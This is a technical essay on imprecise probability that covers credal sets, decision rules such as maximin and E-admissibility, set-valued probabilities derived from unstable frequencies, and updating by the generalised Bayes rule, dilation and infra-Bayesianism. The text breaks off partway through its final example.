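The same buying price follows from the agent's other prices without any mention of probability. A bundle of 4 in cash, two tickets on a win and four of the win-or-defeat bets pays 10 for a win, 4 for a draw and 0 for a defeat, exactly like the gamble. The agent values the cash at 4, the tickets at 0.2 each and the bets at 0, which makes 4.4. Troffaes gives the general formula:

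L(f) = sup {α + Σ λᵢL(fᵢ) : α + Σ λᵢfᵢ ≤ f},

where α is an amount of cash, the fᵢ are gambles the agent has already priced, and the λᵢ ≥ 0 are the quantities it buys. In other words, L(f) is the highest total price of any bundle that never pays more than f.

If no distribution satisfies all the constraints, the agent's prices expose it to a sure loss. For example, a buying price of 0.4 for a ticket on a defeat would require l ≥ 0.4. The other judgements would then require w ≥ 0.4 and d ≥ 0.3, so the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.1.

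### What prices reveal about the set

Coherent lower previsions on all gambles correspond one to one with non-empty closed convex sets of distributions. The set for a lower prevision L contains every distribution p for which E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for all gambles f. Conversely, L(f) is the minimum expected value of f over that set. De Cooman and Zaffalon state this result for finitely many outcomes. If the original set is not closed and convex, computing L from it and then constructing the set for L gives the smallest closed convex set that contains the original.

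Some information can therefore be lost. An agent might know that the chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. Its lower and upper previisions would be the same if every value in between were also possible, so nobody could tell from its prices that it has ruled out a fair coin. Convexity also conflicts with independence, as Quaeghebeur demonstrates with a pair of two-valued variables. Two flips of the 1/3 coin both give heads with probability 1/9, and two flips of the 2/3 coin with probability 4/9. An equal mixture of the two gives 5/18, but each flip then has a 1/2 chance of heads, so independence would require 1/4.

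Lower probabilities alone carry even less information. In the football example, the credal set gives a win a probability of 0.2 to 0.7, a draw 0.3 to 0.8 and a defeat 0 to 0.35. With three outcomes, these ranges determine the lower and upper probability of every event. But they also allow the distribution (0.20, 0.45, 0.35), in which a defeat is more likely than a win. An agent that kept only the ranges would lose its third judgement, and its buying price for the gamble would fall from 4.4 to 3.8. Martin (2022) gives this loss of information as one reason for building the theory on expectations. The problem does not arise for a single coin flip, because the range for heads determines the whole set.

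### Two meanings of the set

A credal set can express ignorance about one fixed distribution. In another example of Quaeghebeur's, a cheap blood test on eight people finds one with group AB and two with group O, but cannot tell A from B in the other five. The effectiveness of two treatments depends on blood group, so the expected effectiveness of each lies between 0.425 and 0.4875, depending on how the five divide. An expensive test removes this imprecision by showing that three have group A and two have group B. The expected effectiveness is then 0.45 for the first treatment and 0.4625 for the second, so the second is better.

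De Cooman and Zaffalon reject what they call the *assumption of ideal precision*, the view that a single probability distribution always describes the agent's uncertainty ideally, even if the agent cannot identify it. They note that many of their results are still compatible with this assumption.

A credal set can also describe data that come from no single distribution. In the two-coin sequence, for example, no amount of data will narrow the range to one value that is right for every flip. One distribution over whole sequences does describe the process, however, but it must include the schedule of coins. The literature on credal sets covers this case less. Škulj (2022), in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, touches on it by defining imprecision as a feature of situations that no particular probabilistic model can adequately describe.

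The two meanings lead to different predictions for more than one flip. Suppose two independent flips each have a chance of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. If both use the same coin, with an unknown chance p of heads, the probability that the results differ is 2p(1 − p), which lies between 4/9 and 1/2. If the coin can change between flips, that probability can be as high as 5/9, when one coin has a 1/3 chance of heads and the other has a 2/3 chance.

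Over an infinite sequence the gap is much larger. A credal set built only from coins with a constant bias gives convergence a lower probability of 1. An agent with this set is as certain of convergence as the exchangeable Bayesian agent, even though it admits a range of biases. To allow for the two-coin sequence, its credal set must include distributions in which the bias changes from flip to flip. Non-convergent environments therefore call for the second meaning, in which the range describes the data and not only the agent's ignorance. Walley's prices make sense under either meaning, because they are only the prices at which the agent is willing to buy and sell.

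### Choosing an action

With a single distribution, the agent can choose the action with the highest expected payoff. With a credal set, the best action may depend on which member of the set it uses. Suppose the chance of heads is between 1/3 and 2/3 and the agent has three options:

| Action | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 30 | 0 | 10 to 20 |
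| Bet on tails | 0 | 30 | 10 to 20 |
| Play safe | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Four well-known rules disagree about them:

| Rule | An action passes if | Actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | its lower prevision is the highest | Play safe |
| E-admissibility | it has the highest expected payoff under at least one distribution in the set | Both bets |
| Maximality | no other action has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set | All three |
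| Interval dominance | no other action's lower prevision is above its upper prevision | All three |

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin its best-known justification in 1989 by deriving it from axioms about preferences. E-admissibility is associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, and maximality with Walley.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. Playing safe is not E-admissible because every member would rank one of the bets above it. If the chance of heads is at least 1/2, the bet on heads has an expected payoff of at least 15, and otherwise the bet on tails does. But playing safe is maximal because the members do not all prefer the same bet to it, since each bet has an expected payoff of only 10 at one end of the range.

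A fourth action, which pays 31 on heads and loses 4 on tails, shows how the last two rules differ. Maximality rejects it because the bet on heads has a higher expected payoff for every p in the range, by 4 − 5p, which is at least 2/3. Interval dominance keeps it because its expected payoff can be as high as 19.3, above the 12 from playing safe. Interval dominance compares the best case for one action with the worst case for another, even though the same coin decides both. However, it needs less computation, about 2n linear programmes for n actions by Troffaes's count, compared with n² − n for maximality. Troffaes suggests using it as a first filter.

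Troffaes also proves how the rules are related after removing any action for which another does at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one. Every remaining E-admissible action is maximal, and every maximal action passes interval dominance. Every maximin action is also maximal, but it need not be E-admissible, and playing safe is an example here.

A good argument against playing safe in this example is that the agent could flip its own fair coin to choose between the bets. Its expected payoff would then be 15, whatever the chance of heads on the coin it is betting on. Troffaes makes the same argument about a similar option. If the agent can randomise like this, maximality and E-admissibility always agree, and in this example maximin also recommends choosing between the bets at random.

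When new information shrinks the credal set, maximin may switch to a different action, while the other three rules can only reject more actions. If the agent learns that the chance of heads is at least 0.45, the lower prevision of the bet on heads rises to 13.5, and maximin switches from playing safe to taking the bet. Maximin has the advantage of usually selecting a single action even under complete ignorance, when the other rules may give the agent no guidance. Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against using maximin for sequences of decisions. Adam Elga objects to unsharp beliefs in general, because they can permit an agent to refuse two bets that together guarantee a profit.

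The choice of credal set can matter as much as the choice of rule. On the two-coin sequence, an agent that always bets on heads eventually averages between 13.3 and 15 per flip, and one that always bets on tails averages between 15 and 16.7. Both do better than playing safe. The range from 1/3 to 2/3 is right for a single flip, but an agent using maximin with that range guards against the worse coin on every flip, even though neither coin stays in use forever. For an agent that cares about its long-run average, the relevant range is 4/9 to 1/2, within which the frequency of heads keeps swinging. With that range, maximin selects the bet on tails.

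## Can a set of probabilities be read off from unstable frequencies?

Every infinite sequence of outcomes determines a set of probabilities, whether or not its frequencies converge, but the set depends on which frequencies the agent measures. In the two-coin sequence, the frequency over all flips gives a range from 4/9 to 1/2, while the frequencies in well-chosen subsequences give one from 1/3 to 2/3. Estimating either range from a finite record requires further assumptions.

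The starting point for this work is Richard von Mises's theory of 1919, which defined probability only for a *collective*. This is an infinite sequence of outcomes that satisfies two axioms:

- Convergence: the relative frequency of each event has a limit, which is the event's probability.
- Randomness: the limit is the same in every subsequence that an allowed *selection rule* picks out.

A selection rule picks out trials using only their position in the sequence and the earlier outcomes, as in "every odd-numbered flip" or "every flip that follows three heads". Von Mises called the randomness axiom the law of the excluded gambling system, because a gambler could use a rule that changed the frequency to choose when to bet. The two-coin sequence breaks both axioms. If the 1/3 coin and the 2/3 coin alternated instead, the frequency of heads would converge to 1/2, but the sequence would still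 break the randomness axiom, because the odd-numbered flips would all come from one coin and have a different frequency.

No sequence of any interest satisfies the randomness axiom for every possible rule. As Kamke objected, if a sequence contains infinitely many heads, some list of trial numbers picks out exactly the heads, even if nobody could know that list in advance. Von Mises therefore allowed only a set of rules chosen for the problem at hand. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed using all computable rules, but Fröhlich and colleagues see no compelling reason to make that choice universal. (Jean Ville made a separate objection, that selection rules do not exclude every successful betting strategy.)

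Without the convergence axiom, the frequencies may have no limit for the selection rules to preserve. The first attempts to replace the axiom changed the idea of chance.

### Chances that are intervals

In *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, Walley and Fine (1982) proposed that a repeatable experiment can have an interval as its objective chance. Ordinary probability describes poorly understood variation in outcomes, and they suggested that intervals could describe poorly understood variation in the chances themselves. In their main model, every trial has the same lower and upper probability, and independence means that these bounds multiply. For example, if the chance of heads is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3, two heads in a row have a lower probability of 1/9 and an upper probability of 4/9.

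A version of the law of large numbers holds in this model. The lower probability that the frequency of heads is within any fixed distance of the interval goes to 1. But the model gives almost no information about whether the frequency settles inside the interval. Walley and Fine called a record unstable if the frequency at some trial between k and n differed from the frequency at trial n by at least ε. If k grows with n, but more slowly, then for small enough ε the lower probability of instability goes to 0 and its upper probability goes to 1. They could prove only that instability is "favoured", meaning that the lower probability of stability becomes negligible compared with the lower probability of instability.

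Kumar and Fine wanted a model in which divergence is certain. Their motivating case was flicker noise, a slow fluctuation in electronic components that appears to be stationary and bounded but to have unstable averages. No single stationary probability measure can describe such a process, so they looked for a stationary lower probability that gives divergence a value of 1. They found examples, but also proved that none of them can have both of these properties:

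- *Domination*: at least one ordinary probability distribution gives every event at least its lower probability. Without this, the agent's prices expose it to a sure loss.
- *Continuity from below*: if a growing series of events, each decided by finitely many trials, has A as its union, their lower probabilities rise to that of A. This connects finite records to statements about limits.

The proof takes a distribution that dominates the lower probability and averages it over shifts in time. The average is stationary, and it still dominates the lower probability, which shifts do not change. Frequencies converge with probability 1 under any stationary distribution, so the average gives divergence a probability of 0. By continuity, the domination extends from finite events to divergence, so the lower probability of divergence must also be 0.

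Papamarcou and Fine later found a stationary, continuous model in which divergence has lower probability 1, but it lacks domination, which is a serious drawback for an agent that intends to bet. A second result, from *Unstable Collectives and Envelopes of Probability Measures* (Papamarcou and Fine, 1991), is more useful here. It shows that unstable frequencies are compatible with a form of von Mises's randomness axiom. Certain long-run properties of the sequence, such as its upper probabilities, can be the same in every subsequence that the selection rules pick out, even though the frequencies have no limit.

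Fröhlich and Williamson find it unclear what an interval-valued chance would mean as a description of how data arise. They prefer to give every trial an ordinary probability that can change from trial to trial. This gives up stationarity, but it keeps domination and continuity and still allows frequencies to diverge. It seems the better choice for an agent that faces changing conditions.

### From cluster points to a credal set

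Victor Ivanenko and Valery Labkovsky, in work that began in the 1980s, started with no probabilities at all, only a sequence of outcomes. They were interested in social phenomena, where they expected ordinary randomness to break down because people act deliberately. Fröhlich and colleagues simplified their construction and connected it to Walley's lower and upper previsions. For finitely many outcomes, it works like this:

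1. After n trials, the relative frequencies of the outcomes add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution rₙ.
2. The sequence r₁, r₂, … has at least one cluster point, because the distributions on a finite set of outcomes form a closed and bounded region.
3. The set C of all its cluster points takes the place of von Mises's limit.

If the frequencies converge, C contains a single distribution. Otherwise it contains all the distributions to which the frequencies keep returning.

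The same set describes the long-run average of every gamble. The average payoff of a gamble f over n trials is its expected value under rₙ, and the cluster points of these averages are exactly the values E_p(f) for p in C. The lowest and highest of them are

L(f) = lim inf E_{rₙ}(f) and U(f) = lim sup E_{rₙ}(f).

U is a coherent upper prevision, so it is subadditive, meaning that U(f + g) ≤ U(f) + U(g). This holds because the averages of f and g may peak at different times. In the two-coin sequence, a gamble that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails has a lower prevision of 7/9 and an upper prevision of 1.

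These bounds also make sense as prices. Suppose the agent buys f on every trial for a fixed price α and cares only about its long-run average. Its average profit is the average payoff minus α, so it avoids returning for ever to an average loss of some fixed size exactly when α ≤ L(f). The argument depends on the agent taking the same gamble on every trial. It gives no reason to pay L(f) for a single one. (Conditional frequencies, which count only the trials where some event occurred, yield a rule for updating these prices, the generalised Bayes rule.)

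With two outcomes, C is always an interval or a point. With three or more, it need not be convex. Suppose a sequence consists of a run of a's, then b's, then c's, then a's again, with each run twice as long as the last. Its frequencies end up circling a triangle with these corners:

| At the end of a run of | Frequency of a | Frequency of b | Frequency of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
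| b | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |
| c | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

Only the outline of the triangle belongs to C. The frequencies eventually stay away from the even distribution, with 1/3 for each outcome, because it lies inside the triangle. The prices would be the same if C were the whole triangle, so an agent that needs only prices can use the whole triangle as a credal set.

### A sequence for every set

The construction also works in reverse. Fröhlich and Williamson show, as a special case of a more general theorem, that for finitely many outcomes, any non-empty, closed and connected set of distributions is the set of cluster points of some sequence's relative frequencies. So any coherent upper prevision an agent might hold, for whatever reason, matches the long-run averages of some possible sequence.

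Frequencies can follow any connected path because new outcomes pull them in a known direction. If the frequencies after n trials are r, adding m outcomes with frequencies q changes them to

(n·r + m·q)/(n + m),

which is a point on the straight line from r to q. To build a sequence for a set C:

1. Choose a chain of distributions in C, with each link shorter than 1/10, that passes within 1/10 of every point of C.
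2. Add outcomes in the proportions of the next distribution in the chain until the frequencies are close to it, and then move on to the one after.
3. At the end of the chain, go back to the start the same way.
4. Repeat with 1/100 in place of 1/10, then 1/1,000, and so on.

The frequencies return ever more closely to every point of C, and their distance from C shrinks to zero, so C is exactly the set of cluster points. C has to be connected because each new trial moves the frequencies less, which is also why the two-coin sequence's interval has no gaps. It has to be closed because every set of cluster points is closed.

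A sequence of heads and tails can produce the interval from 4/9 to 1/2 without any randomness. If half of the first n outcomes are heads, a run of n/8 tails brings the frequency of heads down to 4/9, and a run of n/8 heads then brings it back to 1/2. Repeating this for ever gives the same overall range as the two-coin sequence, although a gambler who knew the pattern could predict every outcome. The overall range therefore leaves out important information about how predictable the outcomes are.

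### Overall swings and hidden variation

Suppose someone chooses a schedule m₁, m₂, … in advance from a set M of distributions, such as the two coins, and trial i is an independent draw from mᵢ. Let N be a non-empty set of distributions. By Fröhlich and Williamson's theorem, some schedule gives the relative frequencies exactly N as their set of cluster points, with probability one, if and only if N is a closed, connected subset of the closed convex hull of M (the smallest closed convex set that contains M). The construction of a sequence in the previous section is the case where each member of M makes one outcome certain.

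N describes the overall frequency, and M describes the chances behind it. The theorem still holds if the schedule must keep returning to every member of M, or arbitrarily close to it. So the overall frequency can be perfectly stable however much the chances vary. An unstable overall frequency, however, proves that the chances vary, because if m₁, m₂, … converged to one distribution, their running averages would converge to it too, and so would the frequencies.

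Selection rules can expose this variation. If the schedule keeps returning to some distribution m, some rule selects a subsequence whose frequencies converge to m. No rule that depends only on trial numbers can select a subsequence whose frequencies have a cluster point outside the closed convex hull of M.

| Sequence | Overall frequency of heads | Range across subsequences |
|---|---|---|
| One fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
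| 1/3 and 2/3 coins, alternating | 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Two-coin sequence | 4/9 to 1/2 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Runs of n/8 tails, then n/8 heads | 4/9 to 1/2 | 0 to 1 |

A subsequence can be unstable even when the whole sequence is stable. From the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on, a rule can select a run of heads, then a longer run of tails, then a still longer run of heads, with the runs growing fast enough that the frequency of heads in the subsequence never converges.

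### Which interval to use

The difference between the two ranges changed the direction of Fine's research. In 2001 Fierens and Fine began working on how to infer M from data, and tried their methods on records of vowel production. They were then studying persistent swings in the overall frequency. By 2003 they had decided that this approach was inadequate, partly because of how it performed against betting strategies, and turned to the frequencies in subsequences.

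The two-coin sequence illustrates their worry. Suppose an agent uses the overall range and offers on every flip to buy a heads ticket for 4/9 or sell one for 1/2. An opponent who knows the schedule can sell tickets to the agent while the 1/3 coin is in use, for an expected profit of 1/9 each, and buy them while the 2/3 coin is in use, for an expected profit of 1/6 each. Over the first 2²⁰ flips, the opponent would make about 146,000. An agent that offered to buy at 1/3 and sell at 2/3 would lose nothing on average.

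The range from 1/3 to 2/3 can also be too cautious. It can lead an agent that cares about its long-run average to play safe when betting on tails every time would earn more. The overall range gives the right answer in that case because nobody can choose which flips count.

So the agent should use [1/3, 2/3] if it is betting on one flip, if someone else can choose when to bet, or if it has to do well in every part of the data. One of Fröhlich and Williamson's examples of the last case is a predictor that must work for each group in a population, not only on average. The agent should use [4/9, 1/2] if it must commit to one action or one constant forecast and only the total matters, as for an insurer that judges its claims model on all claims together. An agent that can change its forecasts may not need to estimate either range.

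### Estimating the overall range

An agent that does need the overall range could look at how far the frequency has swung so far. But the frequency after one flip is always 0 or 1, so the earliest values would make the estimated range far too wide. Walley and Fine proposed ignoring an initial stretch that grows with the record. If rⱼ is the frequency of heads after j flips, their estimates of the ends of the range are

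lower estimate = min rⱼ and upper estimate = max rⱼ, over k(n) ≤ j ≤ n,

where k(n) grows without limit, as √n does. A survey from 2026, Cuzzolin's *Statistical inference with belief functions*, still lists their work among the main frequentist approaches to inferring such bounds from data.

The estimator works well on the two-coin sequence. In a record of 2²⁰ flips, √n is 1,024, and the frequency completes ten full swings between flip 1,024 and the last. The estimates are about 0.44 and 0.50, with chance errors of around 0.01 that shrink as the record grows.

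The estimator can fail when the swings lengthen faster. Suppose the 2/3 coin is used up to flip 100, the 1/3 coin from then until flip 10⁶, and the 2/3 coin from then until flip 10¹⁸, with each change coming at the cube of the previous one. The frequency keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. But at flip 10⁶ the estimator looks back only to flip 1,000, when the 1/3 coin has already been in use for 900 flips, so its estimated range is about 0.33 to 0.37. At flip 10¹⁸, the estimated range is 0.666 to 0.667. Both estimates miss most of the range from 1/3 to 2/3, and the same error recurs at every later change of coin.

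Changing k(n) would not solve the problem, because Fröhlich and Williamson prove that for every choice, some schedule makes the swings so slow that the lower estimate never converges. For every sequence, the lowest cluster point of the lower estimates still equals the lowest cluster point of the frequencies, but this is a very weak guarantee, since the running frequency alone has the same property. Walley and Fine had a more encouraging result for their interval-valued model. If k(n) grows more slowly than n but faster than log n, accurate estimates are favoured over inaccurate ones, though only in the same weak sense in which instability is favoured. Fröhlich and Williamson conjecture that no reasonable estimator can succeed for every schedule.

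Fröhlich and Williamson give several reasons not to despair. One is that an agent rarely needs the whole set of cluster points, which could be very complicated, and usually needs only the range of average payoffs for a few actions. Another is that the negative result allows frequencies to swing arbitrarily slowly, and an agent may be willing to rule out the slowest swings. Kumar and Fine had already suggested choosing k(n) first and then including in the model only those schedules for which the estimator succeeds. Finally, Fröhlich and Williamson argue that the real aim is to perform well when frequencies are unstable, and some forecasting methods guarantee this without estimating the range.

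This last reason is the most convincing. Working backwards makes the estimator reliable only if we assume a limit on how fast swings can lengthen. A finite record cannot confirm such a limit, just as it cannot show that a frequency converges.

### Estimating hidden variation

The range across subsequences is easier to estimate in one respect, because the agent does not have to wait for the overall frequency to swing. It lists some selection rules in advance, calculates the frequency in each subsequence, and takes the range of the results. Fierens, Rêgo and Fine proved in 2009 that these frequencies are reliable for a finite set S of rules. With k possible outcomes, consider only the rules that have selected at least m of the first n trials. The probability that any of their observed frequencies differs by ε or more from the average chance over the selected trials is at most

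2k|S| exp(−ε²m²/(2n)).

With 100 rules that each select at least a tenth of the first 2²⁰ flips, the probability of an error of 0.05 or more is at most 0.0008.

The result depends on which rules are on the list. In the two-coin sequence, selecting only the odd-numbered or even-numbered flips doesn't help, because the frequencies in each subsequence swing just as they do in the whole sequence. Selecting flips whose number has 0 as its second binary digit isolates the 1/3 coin, but only someone who already suspected the schedule would try that rule. Rules based on earlier outcomes require less luck. The agent could select every flip for which the previous 100 flips contain more heads than tails, and use a second rule to select those preceded by more tails than heads. After a million flips, the frequencies of heads in the two subsequences would be about 2/3 and 1/3. With around half a million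 flips in each, the agent could safely reject the hypothesis of a single coin with a constant bias.

A finite record can therefore provide strong evidence that hidden variation exists, but not that it is absent. Suppose someone secretly tosses a fair coin before every flip to decide whether to use the 1/3 coin or the 2/3 coin. The outcomes then have the same distribution as flips of a fair coin, and no rule that sees only the earlier outcomes can separate the two coins. In general, with enough data the estimated range will not extend far beyond the true one, but it may be much too narrow if the right rule is not on the list. Adding every conceivable rule would not help, because some would pick out only heads and others only tails, so the estimated range would be 0 to 1 for any sequence that contains both.

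## How is a set of probabilities updated on evidence?

The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. This *generalised Bayes rule* works well when the agent is unsure about something fixed, such as which coin it has. But if the set starts too wide, the agent never learns, and a single observation can turn a precise probability into complete ignorance. An agent that combines the rule with maximin may also abandon its plans. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probabilities, changes the rule so that the agent keeps to its plans.

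### Conditioning every member

Suppose the agent learns that an event B has happened, and every distribution p in its credal set M gives B a positive probability. The new lower prevision of a gamble f is the lowest of the ordinary conditional expectations:

L(f | B) = min E_p(f·1_B) / p(B), over all p in M,

where 1_B equals 1 if B happens and 0 otherwise.

De Cooman and Zaffalon also give the rule as a statement about prices. Imagine a deal in which the agent buys f for a price μ, but the deal is cancelled if B does not happen. L(f | B) is the price at which this deal has a lower prevision of zero:

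L(1_B(f − μ)) = 0.

The two forms agree because the expected value of the deal under p is p(B) × (E_p(f | B) − μ). Since p(B) is positive for every p in the set, the lowest expected value of the deal is zero exactly when μ equals the lowest conditional expectation.

For example, someone picks a coin whose chance of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3 and uses it for every flip. The agent gives the 2/3 coin a probability w between 1/4 and 3/4, so its probability of heads on any one flip, (1 + w)/3, ranges from 0.417 to 0.583. If the first flip is heads, the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin double, from 1/3 to 2/3 at the lower end and from 3 to 6 at the upper end. Then w lies between 2/5 and 6/7, and the probability of heads on the second flip lies between 7/15 and 13/21, or 0.467 and 0.619.

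The second form gives the same lower end. The first flip is heads with probability (1 + w)/3, and both flips are heads with probability (1 + 3w)/9, so μ has to satisfy

min over w of [(1 + 3w)/9 − μ(1 + w)/3] = 0.

At μ = 7/15, the bracket is 0 for w = 1/4 and 4/45 for w = 3/4. It is linear in w, so its minimum between these two values of w is 0.

Unstable frequencies lead to the same rule. Fröhlich and colleagues consider only the trials on which B occurred and take the cluster points of the frequencies among them. As long as the frequency of B stays above some positive number, these give the same upper and lower previsions as conditioning every cluster point of the whole sequence on B. For example, in the sequence of a's, b's and c's with doubling runs, the frequency of a among the trials that are not c swings between 1/3 and 4/5. Conditioning the three corners of the triangle on "not c"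 gives 4/5, 1/3 and 1/3 as the probabilities of a.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls the generalised Bayes rule one of the most widely used updating rules and compares it with two others. Dempster's rule divides one upper probability by another. In the coin example, it divides the upper probability of two heads, 13/36, by that of heads on the first flip, 7/12, which gives 13/21. The Geometric rule does the same with lower probabilities and gives 7/15. Each rule therefore gives one end of the range as a precise answer. That precision seems unjustified, because the agent cannot learn from one flip which w was right.

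### Learning nothing, or too much

How fast the range narrows depends on how wide it was initially. If an agent starts with w between 1/4 and 3/4, then once heads lead tails by ten, it has w between 0.997 and 0.9997. If w could initially be as low as one in a million, the agent needs a lead of about 30 to reach similar certainty. If w could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, no lead is enough, because a lead of d multiplies the odds by 2^d, but the set always contains a distribution whose initial odds were low enough to cancel this. This failure to learn, called *inertia*, keeps the range for the next flip at 1/3 to 2/3 forever, even though one coin has produced all the data.

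A vacuous set over whole sequences has a more extreme version of the same problem. However the earlier flips landed, some distributions in the set give heads probability 1 on the next flip, and others give tails probability 1.

The rule must also be amended when the lower probability of the evidence is zero, because the equation for μ may then have many solutions. The most cautious choice is to assume only that f pays at least its worst payoff when B happens. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe a less cautious choice, *regular extension*, which applies Bayes' rule to the distributions that give B a positive probability and ignores the rest. It does not prevent inertia in a vacuous set, because many distributions that favor opposite conclusions remain.

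Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* cures inertia by limiting how stubborn any one distribution can be. For coin flips, the set contains every prior of the form Beta(st, s(1 − t)) with t between 0 and 1, where s is a fixed number, usually 1 or 2. Each prior is worth s imaginary flips, of which a share t were heads. After k heads in n real flips, it gives heads a probability of (k + st)/(n + s), so the range over the whole set is

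[k/(n + s), (k + s)/(n + s)].

With s = 2, the range is 0 to 1 before the first flip and 0.58 to 0.75 after seven heads in ten. The same formula applies to an outcome seen k times in n trials, however many possible outcomes there are. The model relies on regular extension because the lower probability of a first head is zero. De Cooman and Zaffalon note that the more cautious choice would leave the model's conclusions completely vacuous.

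The width of the interval is s/(n + s), which shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the data. That is appropriate if the agent is ignorant of a fixed chance, but on the two-coin sequence it makes the agent as overconfident as one with a single prior. With s = 2, the interval is 0.000002 wide after 2²⁰ flips, and its midpoint is exactly the forecast of Laplace's rule of succession. The agent is therefore making the exchangeable Bayesian's forecasts with a tiny margin on either side, and it misses every change of coin for the same reason as the Bayesian does.

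### Staying imprecise while the world changes

A set can be given deliberate inertia, so that past data never narrow it. The simplest way is to let the chance of heads at each flip be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, whatever has happened before. Conditioning on any record then leaves the range for the next flip unchanged. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* for cases where an adversary may be choosing the chances, since a run of good results could be meant to mislead the agent. The drawback on the two-coin sequence is that the agent never learns that each coin stays in use for a long run.

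A compromise is to add only a little imprecision at each step. The Bayesian switching agent assumed that the coins swap with a fixed probability α before each flip. Suppose instead that α can be anywhere from 1/10,000 to 1/100 and can change from flip to flip. During a long run of the 2/3 coin, the agent's range for the next flip is typically about 0.01 wide and lies just below 2/3. When the coin changes, the distributions with frequent swaps shift to the 1/3 coin after about a dozen flips, while those with rare swaps take about 30. Between those points, the range covers most of the distance from 1/3 to 2/3, and afterward it narrows again and lies just above 1/3.

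The lower limit on α matters because, if α could be zero at every flip, the coin would never change under some distributions. After half a million flips of the 2/3 coin, it would take about half a million flips of the other coin before those distributions gave the other coin the higher probability. The range would stay wide throughout that time.

Another approach is to use hypotheses that are themselves sets. An agent might consider two:

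- H: odd-numbered flips are always heads, and even-numbered flips have a chance of heads anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.
- K: every flip has a chance of heads anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

The generalised Bayes rule does not let the agent become confident of H, which would allow it to predict the odd-numbered flips exactly and stay imprecise about the others. Suppose each hypothesis starts with weight 1/2, and the ten odd-numbered flips among the first 20 are all heads. Each odd flip favours H by a factor of at least 3/2. The even flips should be irrelevant, but the set includes combinations in which H gives each observed result a probability of 1/3 and K gives it 2/3, which favours K by a factor of 2 for each flip. The odds for H can therefore be as low as (3/4)¹⁰, or 0.056. Even though every odd-numbered flip so far was heads, the agent's lower probability for heads on flip 21 has fallen from 0.67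 to 0.37.

### When evidence widens the range

Evidence can widen a range even in a much simpler case. Someone flips a fair coin and hides the result. A second coin lies in a sealed box. The agent knows nothing about which side of the second coin is up, except that this is independent of the flip, so the probability p that it shows heads can be anything from 0 to 1. A referee who can see both coins then announces whether they match.

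1. The probability of a match is p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2, whatever p is.
2. The probability of a match with the flip showing heads is p/2.
3. The probability that the flip is heads is therefore p after "match" and, by the same reasoning, 1 − p after "no match".

Before the announcement, the agent's probability for heads was exactly 1/2. Afterwards it ranges from 0 to 1, whichever announcement the referee makes. This is *dilation*, in which every possible result of an observation widens the range. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain models dilation also appears asymptotically, as the amount of data grows, so more data need not help.

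The wide range produced by dilation accurately describes what the agent knows, even though it looks absurd. After "match", the flip is heads exactly when the sealed coin is, and the agent knows nothing about the sealed coin. De Cooman and Zaffalon give a more practical example of evidence that widens a range. A medical test shows with certainty whether a patient has a disease that affects 1% of patients, but the result goes missing. If results go missing at random, the patient is healthy with probability 0.99. If only positive results go missing, the patient is certainly ill, and if only negative ones do, the patient is certainly healthy. A doctor who has no idea why results go missing can only put the probability that the patient is healthy between 0 and 1, and can narrow that range only by finding out more about the test.

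A value of p that makes heads unlikely after "match" makes it likely after "no match". The trouble arises because an agent that looks only at the range for the announcement it has heard loses this connection.

### Abandoned plans

Suppose the agent will hear the referee and then choose between a bet on the hidden flip, which pays 5 on heads and nothing on tails, and a certain payment of 2. Before the announcement it has four possible plans:

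| Plan | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bet whatever the referee says | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bet only after "match" | 1 + 2.5p | 1 |
| Bet only after "no match" | 3.5 − 2.5p | 1 |
| Never bet | 2 | 2 |

Using maximin, the agent chooses the first plan. The referee then says "match". The bet is now worth 5p, which could be as low as 0, so the agent takes the certain 2. It would have done the same after "no match". This is *dynamic inconsistency*: the agent makes a plan, learns only what it expected to learn, and then prefers to do something else.

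With a single distribution this cannot happen. The value of a plan is then a sum of one term for each announcement, so the best plan is also best after each announcement separately. With a set, the worst p for the bet is 0 after "match" and 1 after "no match", and no single p is worst in both cases. Each half of the plan has a lower prevision of 0, but the whole plan has one of 2.5. (This is the superadditivity of lower previsions.)

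The agent would even pay up to 0.5 to keep the referee quiet, because without an announcement it would take the bet, which is worth 2.5. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps maximin but has the agent remember more. It replaces each distribution μ with a pair (λμ, b), where λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, both at least zero. The pair gives a payoff f the value

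λE_μ(f) + b,

and the agent judges an option by its lowest value over all the pairs. A set of such pairs, subject to some technical conditions, is an *infradistribution*. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

Let g be the payoff that the agent's plan earns in each complete history. When the agent observes B, the update that Aryal and colleagues set out has three steps:

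1. Restrict the measure λμ to the histories in which B happens, without scaling it back up.
2. Add to b the expected payoff from the histories that B rules out, λE_μ((1 − 1_B)g).
3. Renormalise the whole set, so that a constant payoff of 0 has a lowest value of 0 and a constant payoff of 1 has a lowest value of 1.

The third step subtracts the same number from every pair's value and divides every result by a second number, so it does not change which option is best. The table leaves this step out.

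In the bet with the sealed coin, the agent planned to bet whatever the referee said. Values are linear in p, so it only needs to track the two extremes. After "match", they are:

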